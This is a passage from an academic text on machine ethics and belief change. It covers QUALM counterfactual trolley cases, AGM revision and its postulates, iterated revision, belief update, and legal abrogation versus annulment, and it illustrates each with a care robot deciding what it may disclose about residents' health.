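In the princess story the rules change while the facts about the guards stay the same. The case of the trolley in the fog is the reverse. The doctrine of double effect stays fixed, and its verdict on the diversion changes once the agent learns that the side track loops back towards the five. In slightly shortened form, the program is:

```
runs_side ← divert.
hit(Y) ← runs_side, on_side(Y).
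saved ← straight, runs_side.
saved ← loop, hit(Y), heavy(Y).
straight ← foggy.
loop ← not foggy.
foggy.   on_side(man).   heavy(man).
```

The fifth and sixth rules are better understood as describing what shape the agent believes the track has, because a literal reading would make the track's actual shape depend on the weather.

Saptawijaya and Pereira express the doctrine as a counterfactual test that they apply to this program from outside, rather than as a rule within it. They ask whether the agent would still have reached its goal if the harm had not happened. If not, the harm was a means to the goal and the action is impermissible. Their approach in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* is inspired by Judea Pearl's causal models. QUALM uses abduction to fix the background, here that the agent diverted the trolley. It then makes a temporary update that changes the past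 event, and checks what follows.

| | While `foggy` holds | After the fog lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Side track, according to the store | straight | loop |
| Five saved if the agent diverts | yes | yes |
| Five saved if the trolley then misses the man | yes | no |
| The man's death | side effect | means |
| Double effect | permits | forbids |

The external update that cancels `foggy` determines which of the two rules for `saved` applies, and therefore whether the rescue depends on hitting the man, but it doesn't change any rules.

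The agent can now check whether the five would have survived if it had known about the loop and had not diverted the trolley. QUALM keeps the present knowledge that the track loops, removes `divert`, and cannot derive `saved`. So the five would have died, and the diversion was permissible given what the agent knew at the time. Saptawijaya and Pereira offer this as the agent's justification, but note that it would not have diverted the trolley if it had known then what it knows now.

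That defence appeals both to what the agent knew and to the five deaths. The first appeal is faithful to double effect. The second compares outcomes, and double effect does not let a good outcome excuse harm used as a means. An informed agent that followed the doctrine would have had to let the five die, so the defence excuses the decision made in ignorance but does not permit the agent to repeat it once informed.

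An agent needs another principle to justify diverting the trolley onto a loop. Saptawijaya and Pereira use the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which forbids acting in order that a harm occurs but can permit acting because it will occur. Under this doctrine, the agent may divert the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

Their next example shows how much these verdicts depend on the encoding. The agent learns that the man on the track is too light to stop the trolley, so it pushes a heavy cart from a bridge onto the side track. It then learns that a heavy man was inside the cart. Saptawijaya and Pereira report that, by the counterfactual test, hitting this man was a means of saving the five, and they invoke triple effect to excuse it. The rules printed in the chapter give a different result because they also list the cart as heavy enough to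 stop the trolley. If the trolley had missed the man, it would still have hit the cart and the five would have lived. By that test his death is a side effect, and double effect already permits the push. To get the published verdict, a programmer would have to change the facts about the cart.

New evidence can also change a verdict by raising or lowering a probability. In a courtroom example, which the group built on a separate probabilistic system, a man has fallen from a bridge and a jury must decide whether the accused pushed him on purpose. The probability of an intentional push depends on whether the accused was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. A guilty verdict requires a probability of 0.95. Each update about the evidence can move the probability across this fixed threshold.

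### Known answers and a later version

For their earlier trolley programs, which ran on ACORDA, Saptawijaya and Pereira counted a decision as appropriate if it matched most people's judgments in psychological experiments. The programs' decisions did match, but the researchers had modelled each dilemma individually, knowing the answer, and the definition of "intentional killing" varied with the rules of each case. The counterfactual test in QUALM improves on this because its form stays the same across dilemmas, though someone still has to write down what causes what in each new case. The work shows that logic programs can express these moral views and changes between them. It includes no tests on dilemmas that the programmers had not encoded, so it gives little indication of how often such an agent would judge correctly in an unfamiliar situation. The experiments that Saptawijaya and Pereira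 reported in 2014 concerned the abduction component and measured, for example, the benefit of reusing stored solutions when debugging faulty programs.

A 2017 version, QUALM*, is applied to an example closer to the care robot. Sabili, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Intelligent Agents via Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abduction and Updating*, model an agent that looks after the residents of a nursing home. When Alice is bored, it can take her to the terrace or the window, but a constraint rules out the garden while it is raining. Once the rainy season ends, the agent deactivates the fact `raining`, and the garden becomes an option again. When Alice is sleepy, the agent proposes her bedroom, among other places, and she refuses to go. Her refusal is an input context, like the princess's ban, so the agent would have to store it separately to remember it next time.

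While building QUALM*, Sabili and colleagues found a fault in how the earlier design combined updating with stored solutions. They took a goal that two rules could satisfy, each by a different action, and switched one rule off at step 3. A query at step 4 still returned both actions. The system had registered the change, but the context attached to the change did not match the context of the stored solution, so the newer information did not override the older. In the princess story, this kind of fault could leave `fight(spider)` among the robot's options after someone had switched the knight rule off. They fixed it by keeping, for every goal, a list of the times its rules went on or off, and checking that list before reusing a stored solution.

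## When new information contradicts old beliefs, what should be given up?

In EVOLP, a conflict arises between two rules with opposite heads, and the newer rule overrides the older one. But a new sentence may contradict several old ones taken together without contradicting any one of them, as in the regulation about Brasilia. In that case, knowing which sentence is newest doesn't determine which old ones to give up.

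The legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson studied this problem in the early 1980s as a question about legal codes. Other norms may imply the one an authority wants to remove, so there can be several ways to remove it. Peter Gärdenfors was meanwhile studying how changes of belief relate to conditional sentences ("if this were so, that would be so"). In 1985 the three published the theory now known by their initials, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AGM and the theories that grew out of it still form the core of research on belief revision.

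AGM represents what an agent believes as a belief set K. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of A, then K = Cn(K). There are three operations on K:

- Expansion, `K+p`, adds p and removes nothing. It equals Cn(K ∪ {p}) and may be inconsistent.
- Contraction, `K÷p`, gives up p and adds nothing.
- Revision, `K*p`, adds p and gives up whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* lists three principles behind revision: the agent accepts the new sentence, keeps its beliefs consistent, and changes them as little as possible. AGM requires acceptance because it treats new information as more reliable than old beliefs, which is risky for a robot that talks to strangers. Freund and Lehmann's *Belief revision and rational inference* (1994) points out that AGM also assumes the agent's knowledge changes while the world stays the same. AGM is therefore better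 suited to correcting mistaken beliefs than to tracking changes in the world.

### The postulates

AGM does not prescribe a single procedure. It sets out postulates, conditions that any rational operation should meet. These are the postulates for contraction:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | `K÷p = Cn(K÷p)` | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | If `p ∉ Cn(∅)`, then `p ∉ Cn(K÷p)` | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth. |
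| Inclusion | `K÷p ⊆ K` | Contraction adds nothing. |
| Vacuity | If `p ∉ Cn(K)`, then `K÷p = K` | If the agent never believed p, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If `p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅)`, then `K÷p = K÷q` | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |
| Recovery | `K ⊆ (K÷p)+p` | Adding p again brings back every old belief. |
| Conjunctive overlap | `(K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p ∧ q)` | A belief that survives giving up p and also survives giving up q survives giving up "p and q". |
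| Conjunctive inclusion | If `p ∉ K÷(p ∧ q)`, then `K÷(p ∧ q) ⊆ K÷p` | If giving up "p and q" costs the agent p, it keeps no more than it would by giving up p alone. |

Two equations link contraction and revision:

```
Levi identity:     K*p  =  (K ÷ ¬p) + p
Harper identity:   K÷p  =  K ∩ (K * ¬p)
```

By the Levi identity, an agent revises by first giving up the opposite of the new sentence and then adding the sentence. By the Harper identity, it gives up p by keeping only those old beliefs that would survive if it came to believe the opposite. The postulates for revision are:

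| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | `K*p = Cn(K*p)` | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | `p ∈ K*p` | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | `K*p ⊆ K+p` | Revision adds no more than expansion would. |
| Vacuity | If `¬p ∉ K`, then `K*p = K+p` | If there is no conflict, the agent simply adds p. |
| Consistency | `K*p` is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input leads to contradiction. |
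| Extensionality | If `p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅)`, then `K*p = K*q` | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | `K*(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K*p)+q` | Revising by "p and q" yields no more than revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If `¬q ∉ Cn(K*p)`, then `(K*p)+q ⊆ K*(p ∧ q)` | It also yields no less, provided q is compatible with `K*p`. |

### One instruction, two ways to obey it

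Suppose the care robot stores two sentences about a visitor, `relative` and `relative → tell`, where the arrow means "if ... then" in classical logic. A nurse then instructs the robot that it may not tell this visitor about the resident's health (`¬tell`). By the Levi identity, the robot must first stop believing `tell` and then add `¬tell`.

To give up `tell`, the robot looks for the largest subsets of its store that do not imply it. Logicians call these subsets remainders. There are two of them here, {`relative`} and {`relative → tell`}. In partial meet contraction, the main construction in the 1985 paper, a selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the agent retains whatever the selected remainders have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that, on belief sets, the operations of this kind are exactly the ones that satisfy the first six postulates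 for contraction. The robot's options are:

| Remainders selected | Store after adding `¬tell` | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| {`relative`} | `relative`, `¬tell` | The robot loses the norm. |
| {`relative → tell`} | `relative → tell`, `¬tell` | The robot concludes `¬relative`. |
| both | `¬tell` | The robot loses the norm and no longer knows whether the visitor is a relative. |

If the robot keeps the norm that relatives may hear about the resident's health, it concludes that this man, who may not, is not a relative. A rule about whom to tell has then changed the robot's belief about who is family, and it might refuse him entry during family visiting hours or leave him off the list of people to phone in an emergency. Classical logic allows this conclusion because the implication from `relative` to `tell` also lets the robot infer `not relative` from `not tell`. A logic program does not, because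 the rule `tell ← relative` can only be used to derive `tell` from `relative`.

The reverse inference is sometimes right. If the nurse was reporting what the home's existing rules imply for this visitor, her remark is good evidence that he is not a relative, but if she was issuing a new ban, it is no evidence of that. The robot receives the same sentence, `¬tell`, in both cases, so it needs another way to decide which beliefs to keep.

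The postulates are too weak to determine which beliefs to give up. Full meet contraction, which selects all the remainders every time, satisfies every postulate. But when an agent uses it to revise a belief set with a sentence that contradicts an old belief, only the new sentence and its consequences remain. The robot would learn that it may not tell this visitor, but would forget the mealtimes and the medication. Maxichoice contraction, which selects a single remainder, leaves the agent with too many beliefs. After such a conflict, the robot would have an opinion on every question it could express, even those it had no information about.

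### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that the agent rank its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up. In the notation of the theory, p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched. The ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

```
Transitivity:      if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r
Dominance:         if p implies q, then p ≤ q
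Conjunctiveness:   p ≤ (p ∧ q)  or  q ≤ (p ∧ q)
Minimality:        if K is consistent, then p is outside K
                   exactly when p ≤ q for all q
Maximality:        if q ≤ p for all q, then p is a logical truth
```

Dominance makes a consequence at least as entrenched as the belief that implies it, because the agent cannot give up the consequence without also giving up the belief. Together with conjunctiveness, dominance makes "p and q" exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q, because giving up either one is enough to give up the conjunction.

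The ordering determines what survives a contraction:

```
q is in K÷p  exactly when  q is in K,
             and either  p < (p ∨ q)  or  p is a logical truth
```

The test uses "p or q" because a revision goes on to add `¬p`, and `¬p` together with "p or q" yields q.

Suppose the home ranks the visitor's kinship above the disclosure norm, so that (`relative → tell`) < `relative`. Together the two sentences imply `tell`, so `tell` must be at least as entrenched as the weaker of them, the norm. But `tell` also implies the norm, so it cannot be more entrenched than the norm, and the two must be equally entrenched. The robot could keep the norm only if `tell` < (`tell ∨ (relative → tell)`). The right-hand side is equivalent to the norm itself, so this condition is not met. The robot can keep `relative`, because `tell ∨ relative` is at least as entrenched as `relative`, which ranks above `tell`.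 It therefore drops the norm, adds `¬tell` and still believes that the man is a relative.

The home has to supply this ranking. The generality of a disclosure norm is no reason to doubt the record of a visitor's kinship, because the norm does not explain who is related to whom. The usual advice on ranking beliefs could mislead the home here. Gärdenfors wanted agents to keep the beliefs with the most explanatory power, which generally means preferring a law of nature to a single factual statement. Because the norm is general, like a law of nature, and the record is a single fact, the home might protect the norm at the expense of the record.

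The ranking also determines who loses out when beliefs conflict. Giving up the norm denies information to every relative it covers, while giving up the kinship record takes away one man's standing as a member of the family. Both outcomes satisfy the AGM postulates, so choosing between them is partly an ethical decision. Hunter (2023) similarly argues in *Ethical Considerations for the Deployment of Logic-Based Models of Reasoning* that operators for repeated revision can satisfy all the accepted postulates and still treat people very differently.

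### Stored sentences and their consequences

The worked example started from a belief base, the robot's two stored sentences, whereas AGM works on belief sets. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed much of the theory of changing belief bases. In this theory, a derived belief disappears once the stored sentences no longer support it.

The difference is clearest in the dispute over recovery, which the encyclopedia calls the most debated postulate of belief change. Recovery seems right for someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again, since she appears to be back where she started. It fails in other cases, such as this one, adapted from the encyclopedia to the care home. The robot believes that Tom is the resident's next of kin, and hence a relative. Reception reports that the visitor list was unreliable, so the robot gives up the belief that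 Tom is a relative, and therefore also the belief that he is next of kin. Later it learns that Tom is a cousin.

A cousin is a relative, so by recovery the robot must again believe that Tom is next of kin. This happens because recovery requires the contracted set to keep "if p, then q" for every old belief q. The robot never stored "if Tom is a relative, he is next of kin", but the sentence followed from its beliefs, so recovery preserves it. If the home shares more with next of kin than with cousins, the robot will now disclose too much. A robot that instead contracts its belief base deletes the stored entry "Tom is next of kin". When it later adds "Tom is a cousin", it concludes only that Tom is a relative.

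*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends recovery, arguing that it captures a central intuition about belief change and that the supposed counterexamples fail, though some of their insight deserves to be kept. Recovery is also hard to remove from the theory of belief sets. One seemingly weaker postulate requires only that any belief the agent loses when giving up p contributed in some way to its believing p, but on belief sets this implies recovery. The construction called severe withdrawal avoids recovery, but it makes agents lose unrelated beliefs. For example, if a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then either giving up the first belief makes her lose the second, or giving up the second makes her lose the first.

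Belief bases avoid these problems but make the result depend on how the sentences are written. If the home had entered "this visitor is a relative, and relatives may be told" as one sentence, the robot would have had to keep or delete both claims together. Konieczny presents the computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates, which rules out such differences by requiring logically equivalent bases to give equivalent results.

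The same problem arises when a norm needs an exception. Suppose the home has 30 residents and the robot stores one general sentence, that it may tell any resident's relatives about her health. Anna objects, and the nurse adds that the robot may not tell Anna's relatives. To keep its records of who is related to whom, the robot has to delete the general sentence, so it also loses the permission for the other 29 residents. A qualified norm, "the robot may tell a resident's relatives unless she has objected", is compatible with the nurse's instruction. It also follows from the old norm, since it grants the same permission in fewer cases. But nobody stored it separately, so the robot loses it when it deletes the old norm.

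A belief set already contains the qualified norm, and a suitable ordering can keep it during revision. But the set also contains many other weakened versions of the norm, and minimal change does not pick out the sensible one. The smallest change is an exception for Anna alone, which keeps the old permission for everyone else, including any resident who objects next week. To get the general exception, someone has to recognise that Anna's objection was the reason for the ban.

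### Tracing what supports a belief

Kernel contraction is another method for belief bases. A kernel for `tell` is a minimal set of stored sentences that implies it, meaning that no sentence can be dropped without losing the implication. To give up `tell`, the agent removes at least one sentence from every kernel. In the original example, the only kernel consists of `relative` and `relative → tell`. If the robot also stores `signed` and `signed → tell` because the resident has signed a consent form, there are two kernels, and removing only `relative → tell` leaves the permission `tell` implied by the second. Kernel contraction includes every partial meet contraction on belief bases, along with some other operations.

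Programmers were tracing reasons in this way before AGM existed. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that marks each belief as "in" or "out" and records its justifications. If `tell` rests only on `relative` and the norm, and a correction from reception takes `relative` out, the program takes `tell` out too. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible, rather than undoing the most recent assumptions first. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version of 1986 records every set of assumptions that would support each belief, along with the combinations that lead to contradiction. A robot using it could switch from "the visitor is a relative" to "the visitor is a stranger" without recomputing everything.

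*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes how a truth maintenance system could carry out kernel contraction. The system already records how the program derived a belief, although some derivations include unnecessary assumptions that need to be removed. But a record of why the robot believes `tell` does not show whether it should give up its belief about kinship or the norm. Almeida and Casals note that the early literature did not systematically address where preferences between beliefs should come from.

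### Revising more than once

The original AGM theory deals with one correction at a time, but a care robot receives a stream of them. The minimality condition on entrenchment puts every sentence outside K at the bottom of the ordering, including `¬tell` before the nurse's ban. Now that the robot believes `¬tell`, that sentence needs a higher position, but AGM does not determine how high, or whether other sentences should move too. Each revision therefore has to produce a new ordering along with the new beliefs, or the next revision will have no suitable ordering to use.

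An equivalent account uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The agent ranks worlds by plausibility and believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. When it revises its beliefs by p, it comes to believe whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where p is true. How the rest of the ranking should change is an open question.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and proposed four more. In each of them, the agent revises first by p and then by q:

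| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then `(K*p)*q = K*q` | A later, more specific sentence makes the earlier one redundant. |
| DP2 | If q implies `¬p`, then `(K*p)*q = K*q` | A later sentence that contradicts the earlier one cancels its effect. |
| DP3 | If `K*q` implies p, then `(K*p)*q` implies p | If q alone would lead the agent to believe p, learning p beforehand does not prevent this. |
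| DP4 | If `K*q` does not imply `¬p`, then `(K*p)*q` does not imply `¬p` | If q alone would not lead the agent to reject p, it still does not after the agent has learned p. |

Revising by p may move the worlds where p is true relative to the worlds where p is false, but it doesn't change the order within either group.

Freund and Lehmann showed that DP2 contradicts AGM if `*` operates on belief sets alone. Revising by a contradiction produces the inconsistent belief set, whatever the agent believed before, so agents that then revise by a logical truth all end up with the same beliefs. By DP2, each agent must also reach these beliefs by revising by the logical truth alone. But that revision leaves a consistent belief set unchanged, so all consistent agents would have to hold identical beliefs. As Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020) recount, Darwiche and Pearl resolved the inconsistency in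 1997 by applying revision to belief states, which contain more than beliefs. Two robots can then believe the same things and still respond differently to the same correction, because their rankings differ.

The four postulates still allow considerable freedom in how an agent revises its beliefs. They are all satisfied by both natural revision, which moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the front, and lexicographic revision, which moves all the p-worlds ahead of all the others. Suppose the robot starts with no opinion and learns, in order, that a visitor is a relative, that the resident has objected to disclosure, and that the visitor is not a relative after all. In the table, R is the world where the visitor is a relative and the resident has not objected, O is the world where he is not a relative and she has objected, RO is the world where both hold, and N is the world where neither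 does. The most plausible worlds come first, and braces mark ties.

| The robot learns | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| he is a relative | {RO, R}, {O, N} | {RO, R}, {O, N} |
| she has objected | RO, R, {O, N} | RO, O, R, N |
| he is not a relative | {O, N}, RO, R | O, N, RO, R |

After the last step, lexicographic revision leaves O in front, so the robot still believes that the resident objected. Natural revision leaves O and N tied, so the robot no longer has an opinion on whether she objected. It has lost that belief because of a correction about one visitor's family ties, and when the resident's sister arrives, it has no reason to keep quiet.

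Hunter's example is a system that screens job applicants. It learns that an applicant belongs to a disadvantaged group, then that the applicant is a registered engineer, and finally that the engineering school lacked accreditation. According to Hunter, natural revision makes the system disregard the applicant's group membership, which could have helped with other openings. Under the usual definition of natural revision, and from a neutral start, this happens only if the system learns about the engineering qualification before the group membership, the reverse of Hunter's order. The care robot does learn its information in the order that causes the loss. Hunter adds that losing old information can be desirable, such as when it comes from a discredited theory. He therefore recommends asking experts in each field how much weight past information should carry, and testing the revision operator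 on real cases from that field.

Lexicographic revision can also discard too much, because it satisfies DP2. Suppose a single message reports that the resident has objected and that the visitor is her nephew, and the robot then learns that she has not objected. This contradicts the message as a whole, so DP2 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if the message had never arrived. Unless it had other grounds for believing that the visitor was her nephew, it loses that belief too. If it had learned of the kinship first and the objection second, in separate messages, a robot using lexicographic revision would still believe he was her nephew. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* calls DP2 controversial and finds that the recovery axiom captures the same intuitions.

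Almeida and Casals also describe radical revision, which discards all worlds where the new sentence is false. If the robot recorded an objection this way, it could never later accept that the resident had withdrawn it.

The newest information is not always the best guide to what an agent should believe. Konieczny reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that when successive messages describe an unchanging world, the agent has no special reason to believe the latest one. If the messages differ in reliability, the agent should weight them accordingly and combine them. On this view, a doctor's note from Monday can outweigh a visitor's remark from Tuesday.

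### Cost and available software

The number of ways to give up a belief can grow exponentially with the number of grounds for it. Suppose permission to tell rests on 20 independent grounds, each a fact with its own rule. The robot has to drop either the fact or the rule from every one, so the store has 2²⁰ remainders, more than a million. It has only 20 kernels, so an algorithm that works with kernels has far less to list here. In general, though, Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as coNP-complete, and they cite other results that place belief change operations in the polynomial hierarchy. Exact revision of a large store can therefore take too long in the worst case, and many systems approximate it, sometimes violating the postulates.

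Almeida and Casals find that software combining the principles of belief revision with practical efficiency is "still relatively rare". Their examples include Tweety, a general-purpose library with AGM-style operators for belief bases, and tools that repair ontologies, which are formal definitions of the concepts in a field such as medicine. Some prototype repair tools use a form of kernel contraction and run as plug-ins for the ontology editor Protégé.

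They also report a lack of systematic experiments comparing AGM implementations with older techniques such as truth maintenance. For example, it is not known when a program that tracks dependencies would outperform a modern solver for logical formulas. Methods for obtaining preferences remain largely ad hoc, so a care home that installed one of these tools would still have to decide whether the robot should give up a norm or a fact about a visitor.

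## Was the agent mistaken, or has the world changed?

AGM revision corrects beliefs about a situation that stays the same. A care robot also has to keep up with changes, such as residents signing consent forms and later withdrawing them. Keller and Winslett noticed in 1985 that this is a different task. Katsuno and Mendelzon call it update and develop a theory of it in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Their examples include a 5% pay rise in a database and the changes that a robot's own actions cause.

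### Two residents and one consent

Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two residents, A and B, has consented to sharing her data, but not which one. It then receives the sentence "A has consented".

Suppose a nurse finds A's old consent form in a drawer. A had consented all along, so the robot rules out the possibility that only B had consented and concludes that B has not. Suppose instead that A signed a form today because the home asked her to. If A had already consented, her signature changes nothing, and if B had, both of them have now consented. The robot therefore doesn't know whether B has consented.

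| Possible world beforehand | Revision by "A has consented" | Update by "A has consented" |
|---|---|---|
| only A has consented | the robot keeps it | it stays the same |
| only B has consented | the robot discards it | it becomes "both have consented" |
| Conclusion about B | she has not consented | unknown |

In symbols, with [p] for the set of worlds where p is true and ⋄ for update:

```
Revision:   [K*p]  =  min([p], ≤K)
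Update:     [K⋄p]  =  the union of  min([p], ≤w)  for all worlds w in [K]
```

Revision uses one ranking, ≤K, and picks the p-worlds closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. Update has a separate ranking ≤w for each world that the agent considers possible, and moves each of them to the nearest p-worlds. As Konieczny explains, an update therefore amounts to revising each world separately, as if the agent were certain of it. One of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates expresses this:

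```
(K1 ∨ K2) ⋄ p   =   (K1 ⋄ p) ∨ (K2 ⋄ p)
```

Freund and Lehmann point out that this postulate contradicts the AGM postulates, so no single operation can satisfy both theories. An update also cannot repair an inconsistent store, because no possible world satisfies such a store and the update therefore has none to change.

Choosing the wrong operation can cause a wrongful disclosure. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of A and B consented, and the home then cancels any consent A may have given. If the robot treats "A has not consented" as a revision, it concludes that B consented and starts sharing B's data. An update avoids this because the robot still considers it possible that only A had consented, in which case nobody consents now. Katsuno and Mendelzon's example has the same structure. Either a book or a magazine is on a table, a robot makes sure that the book is on the floor,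 and an agent that revises its beliefs concludes that the magazine is on the table.

Their postulates do not fully prevent this mistake, as *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) shows. The postulates require each world to be closer to itself than any other world is, but otherwise put few limits on how worlds are ranked by closeness. An operator may therefore start from the world where only A had consented and move to the one where only B has. Aravanis blocks such moves by adding a postulate that an update must not change anything the new sentence does not concern. Some of the original postulates are also disputed. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi examined ten update operations and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable anyway.

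### What a signature reveals about the past

The example depended on the home asking A to sign regardless of what she had done before. Suppose instead that the robot sees that A is consenting for the first time. Then B must have consented earlier, because A had not, and now both have consented. An update cannot produce this conclusion, because it changes every possible world and never rules one out.

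Lang concludes in *Belief Update Revisited* that update is the wrong operation for observations. Updating by p corresponds to performing the action "make p true" without looking at the result. In his example, either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and someone sees Bob leave. Alice was therefore not there and the office is now empty, but the common update operators leave open whether Alice is in. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part ii* (1994) similarly finds that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

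Lang's alternative is to put dates into the sentences and then use revision. Let A1 and B1 stand for consent on Monday, and A2 and B2 for consent on Tuesday. The robot believes that exactly one of A1 and B1 is true, and that consent normally lasts, so A1 ↔ A2 and B1 ↔ B2. The three cases now look different:

| What the robot learns on Tuesday | In dated sentences | Has B consented on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|
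| A had consented all along | A1 | no |
| A consents for the first time | ¬A1 and A2 | yes |
| A signs because the home asked her to | A2, with A1 ↔ A2 suspended | unknown |

Without dates, the robot would receive the same sentence in all three cases.

Dates also help the robot judge what it did earlier. Suppose it shared A's data on Monday, A signed at the home's request on Tuesday, and on Wednesday B proves that she had consented weeks before. Only one of them had consented by Monday, so A had not, and A's signature on Tuesday does not change the fact that the robot shared her data without permission.

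Sometimes the records do not settle the matter. Konieczny describes operators that find the most plausible history behind a series of dated observations, assuming that things stay as they are unless something changes them. If A's consent was valid on Monday but not on Friday, the simplest history contains one withdrawal, which could have come before or after a disclosure on Wednesday.

### When the home withdraws a norm

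Norms raise a similar problem. Suppose that in January the home adopts a norm allowing the robot to tell relatives about residents' health. The robot tells the stepson on 3 March, and the management withdraws the norm in June. Someone then asks whether the robot was allowed to tell him.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of withdrawal, which Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, set out to formalise in 2008. Abrogation usually ends a norm from now on and leaves its past effects standing, so the disclosure in March remains permitted. Annulment removes the norm together with all its effects, whenever they arose. Seen from June, the robot then had no permission in March. (The line is not always sharp, because some abrogations cancel some past effects.)

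Governatori and Rotolo first tried to capture the difference with belief revision, but found problems. In one example, a rule applies the top tax rate to people with high incomes, and Nino has a high income. The belief set contains both "high income" and "top rate". If the agent gives up "high income" and then rebuilds its rules from the remaining conclusions, it gets a rule that applies the top rate regardless of income, so correcting Nino's records changes the tax law. Changing the stored rules directly avoids this, but simply deleting a rule also removes every conclusion that depended on it, including those that an abrogation should preserve.

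Their solution, in the second part of the work, adds time to defeasible logic, in which most rules hold only until an exception or a stronger rule defeats them. Each rule has two dates. One is the time at which the rule is in force, and the other identifies the version of the rulebook that contains it. As Governatori and Rotolo explain, a retroactive change does not alter the old rulebook. It alters what the new rulebook contains about the past. An auditor can therefore ask two questions about 3 March:

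| Was the robot permitted to tell the stepson on 3 March? | After abrogation | After annulment |
|---|---|---|
| according to the rulebook of March | yes | yes |
| according to the rulebook of June | yes | no |

The first row shows that the robot followed the rules it had, which is a defence like the agent's in the foggy trolley case. The second row is relevant to what the home now owes the resident, such as an apology or an attempt to limit how far the information spreads.

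Annulment gets complicated when other conclusions depend on the cancelled one. Governatori and Rotolo work through an abstract example with four rules, which could look like this in the care home:

```
r1:  relative            ⇒  may_tell
r2:  may_tell, asked     ⇒  mailing_list
r3:  mailing_list        ⇒  may_attend
r4:  guardian            ⇒  may_attend
```

The stepson is a relative, has asked for regular news and is the resident's legal guardian. He is therefore on the mailing list for health reports and may attend meetings about her care. If the home abrogates r1, the logic makes the rule's content void. The rule stays in the rulebook but can no longer produce conclusions, and those already drawn carry over to the new version.

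If the home annuls r1, the logic treats the rule as nonexistent, so `may_tell` no longer holds. But `mailing_list` would still hold, because r2 is still valid and its conditions were met when the robot applied it. Governatori and Rotolo therefore add auxiliary rules to mark every conclusion that depends on an annulled conclusion and block those without independent support. The stepson comes off the mailing list but may still attend the meetings, because r4 allows that without r1.

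Abrogation also needs care, because an earlier conclusion can outlast it. In the logic, a conclusion either holds at one moment or persists, and the designer has to choose which. If `may_tell` persists, the robot may go on telling the stepson after June, so the permission should hold only for the day of the visit.

Governatori and Rotolo describe a related problem in welfare law. A 2006 norm classifies anyone earning under 5,000 euros as needy, and needy people get free council housing. In 2007 the limit falls to 3,000 euros, and a new norm gives needy people medical aid. Jurists may want someone who earned 4,000 euros to keep the housing but not the label "needy", which would also entitle them to medical aid. Neither a plain abrogation nor a full annulment gives this result, so someone has to specify which effects survive.

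The two researchers later softened their view of belief revision. Rotolo (2010) reports in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* that methods for revising stored rules can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of both kinds of withdrawal.

### A discovered error or a new convention

Suppose the June rulebook replaces the old permission with `not tell ← relative, not consent`. The management may have decided to run a stricter home, much as it might change the visiting hours, or it may have realised that it was never right to tell relatives about a resident who had not agreed.

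Whether the old norm was an error does not by itself determine whether to annul or abrogate it. The management might believe that the norm was wrong from the start and still only abrogate it, so that nobody can punish staff who relied on it. It might also backdate a new rule for administrative convenience, without thinking that the old one was a mistake. Some changes neither correct an error nor merely adopt a new convention. If relatives used to keep the news to themselves and now post it online, the old norm may have been right in its time, and the same concern for privacy now requires a different one.

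Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for a rule to get wrong. A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, but the robot does need to know how the home regards the change, and the wording of the new rule does not reveal it. The home could store the information alongside the rule:

```
rule:          not tell ← relative, not consent
replaces:      tell ← relative
adopted:       1 June
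applies from:  1 January
reason:        error (silence does not amount to agreement)
```

The two dates determine how the robot classifies the disclosure in March, but the record also needs a reason for the change, because the dates do not distinguish an error from a backdated policy. The reason can affect other norms. For example, the home might also let the robot tell close friends, on the same assumption that a resident who has said nothing agrees. If that assumption was an error, a truth maintenance system that has recorded it as the justification for both norms can withdraw both. If the management only wanted to be stricter with relatives, the norm about friends stays.

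Such reasons fit naturally into Governatori and Rotolo's logic. It represents changes by meta-rules, whose conclusions are rules, much like `assert` in EVOLP. A meta-rule can have conditions, and the finding that prompted a change could be one of them.

When nobody has recorded a reason for the change, the robot can still obey the new norm at once, because the new norm applies from now on under every interpretation. The interpretations differ only about the robot's past actions, so it can list the disclosures it made under the old norm and ask the management how to regard them.

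### Mistakes about what actions do

An agent with sound norms and accurate facts can still reach the wrong verdict if it is wrong about the consequences of its actions. Varzinczak (2014), in *On Action Theory Change*, studies how an agent should correct such beliefs, using the example of a coffee machine. The agent has three kinds of law:

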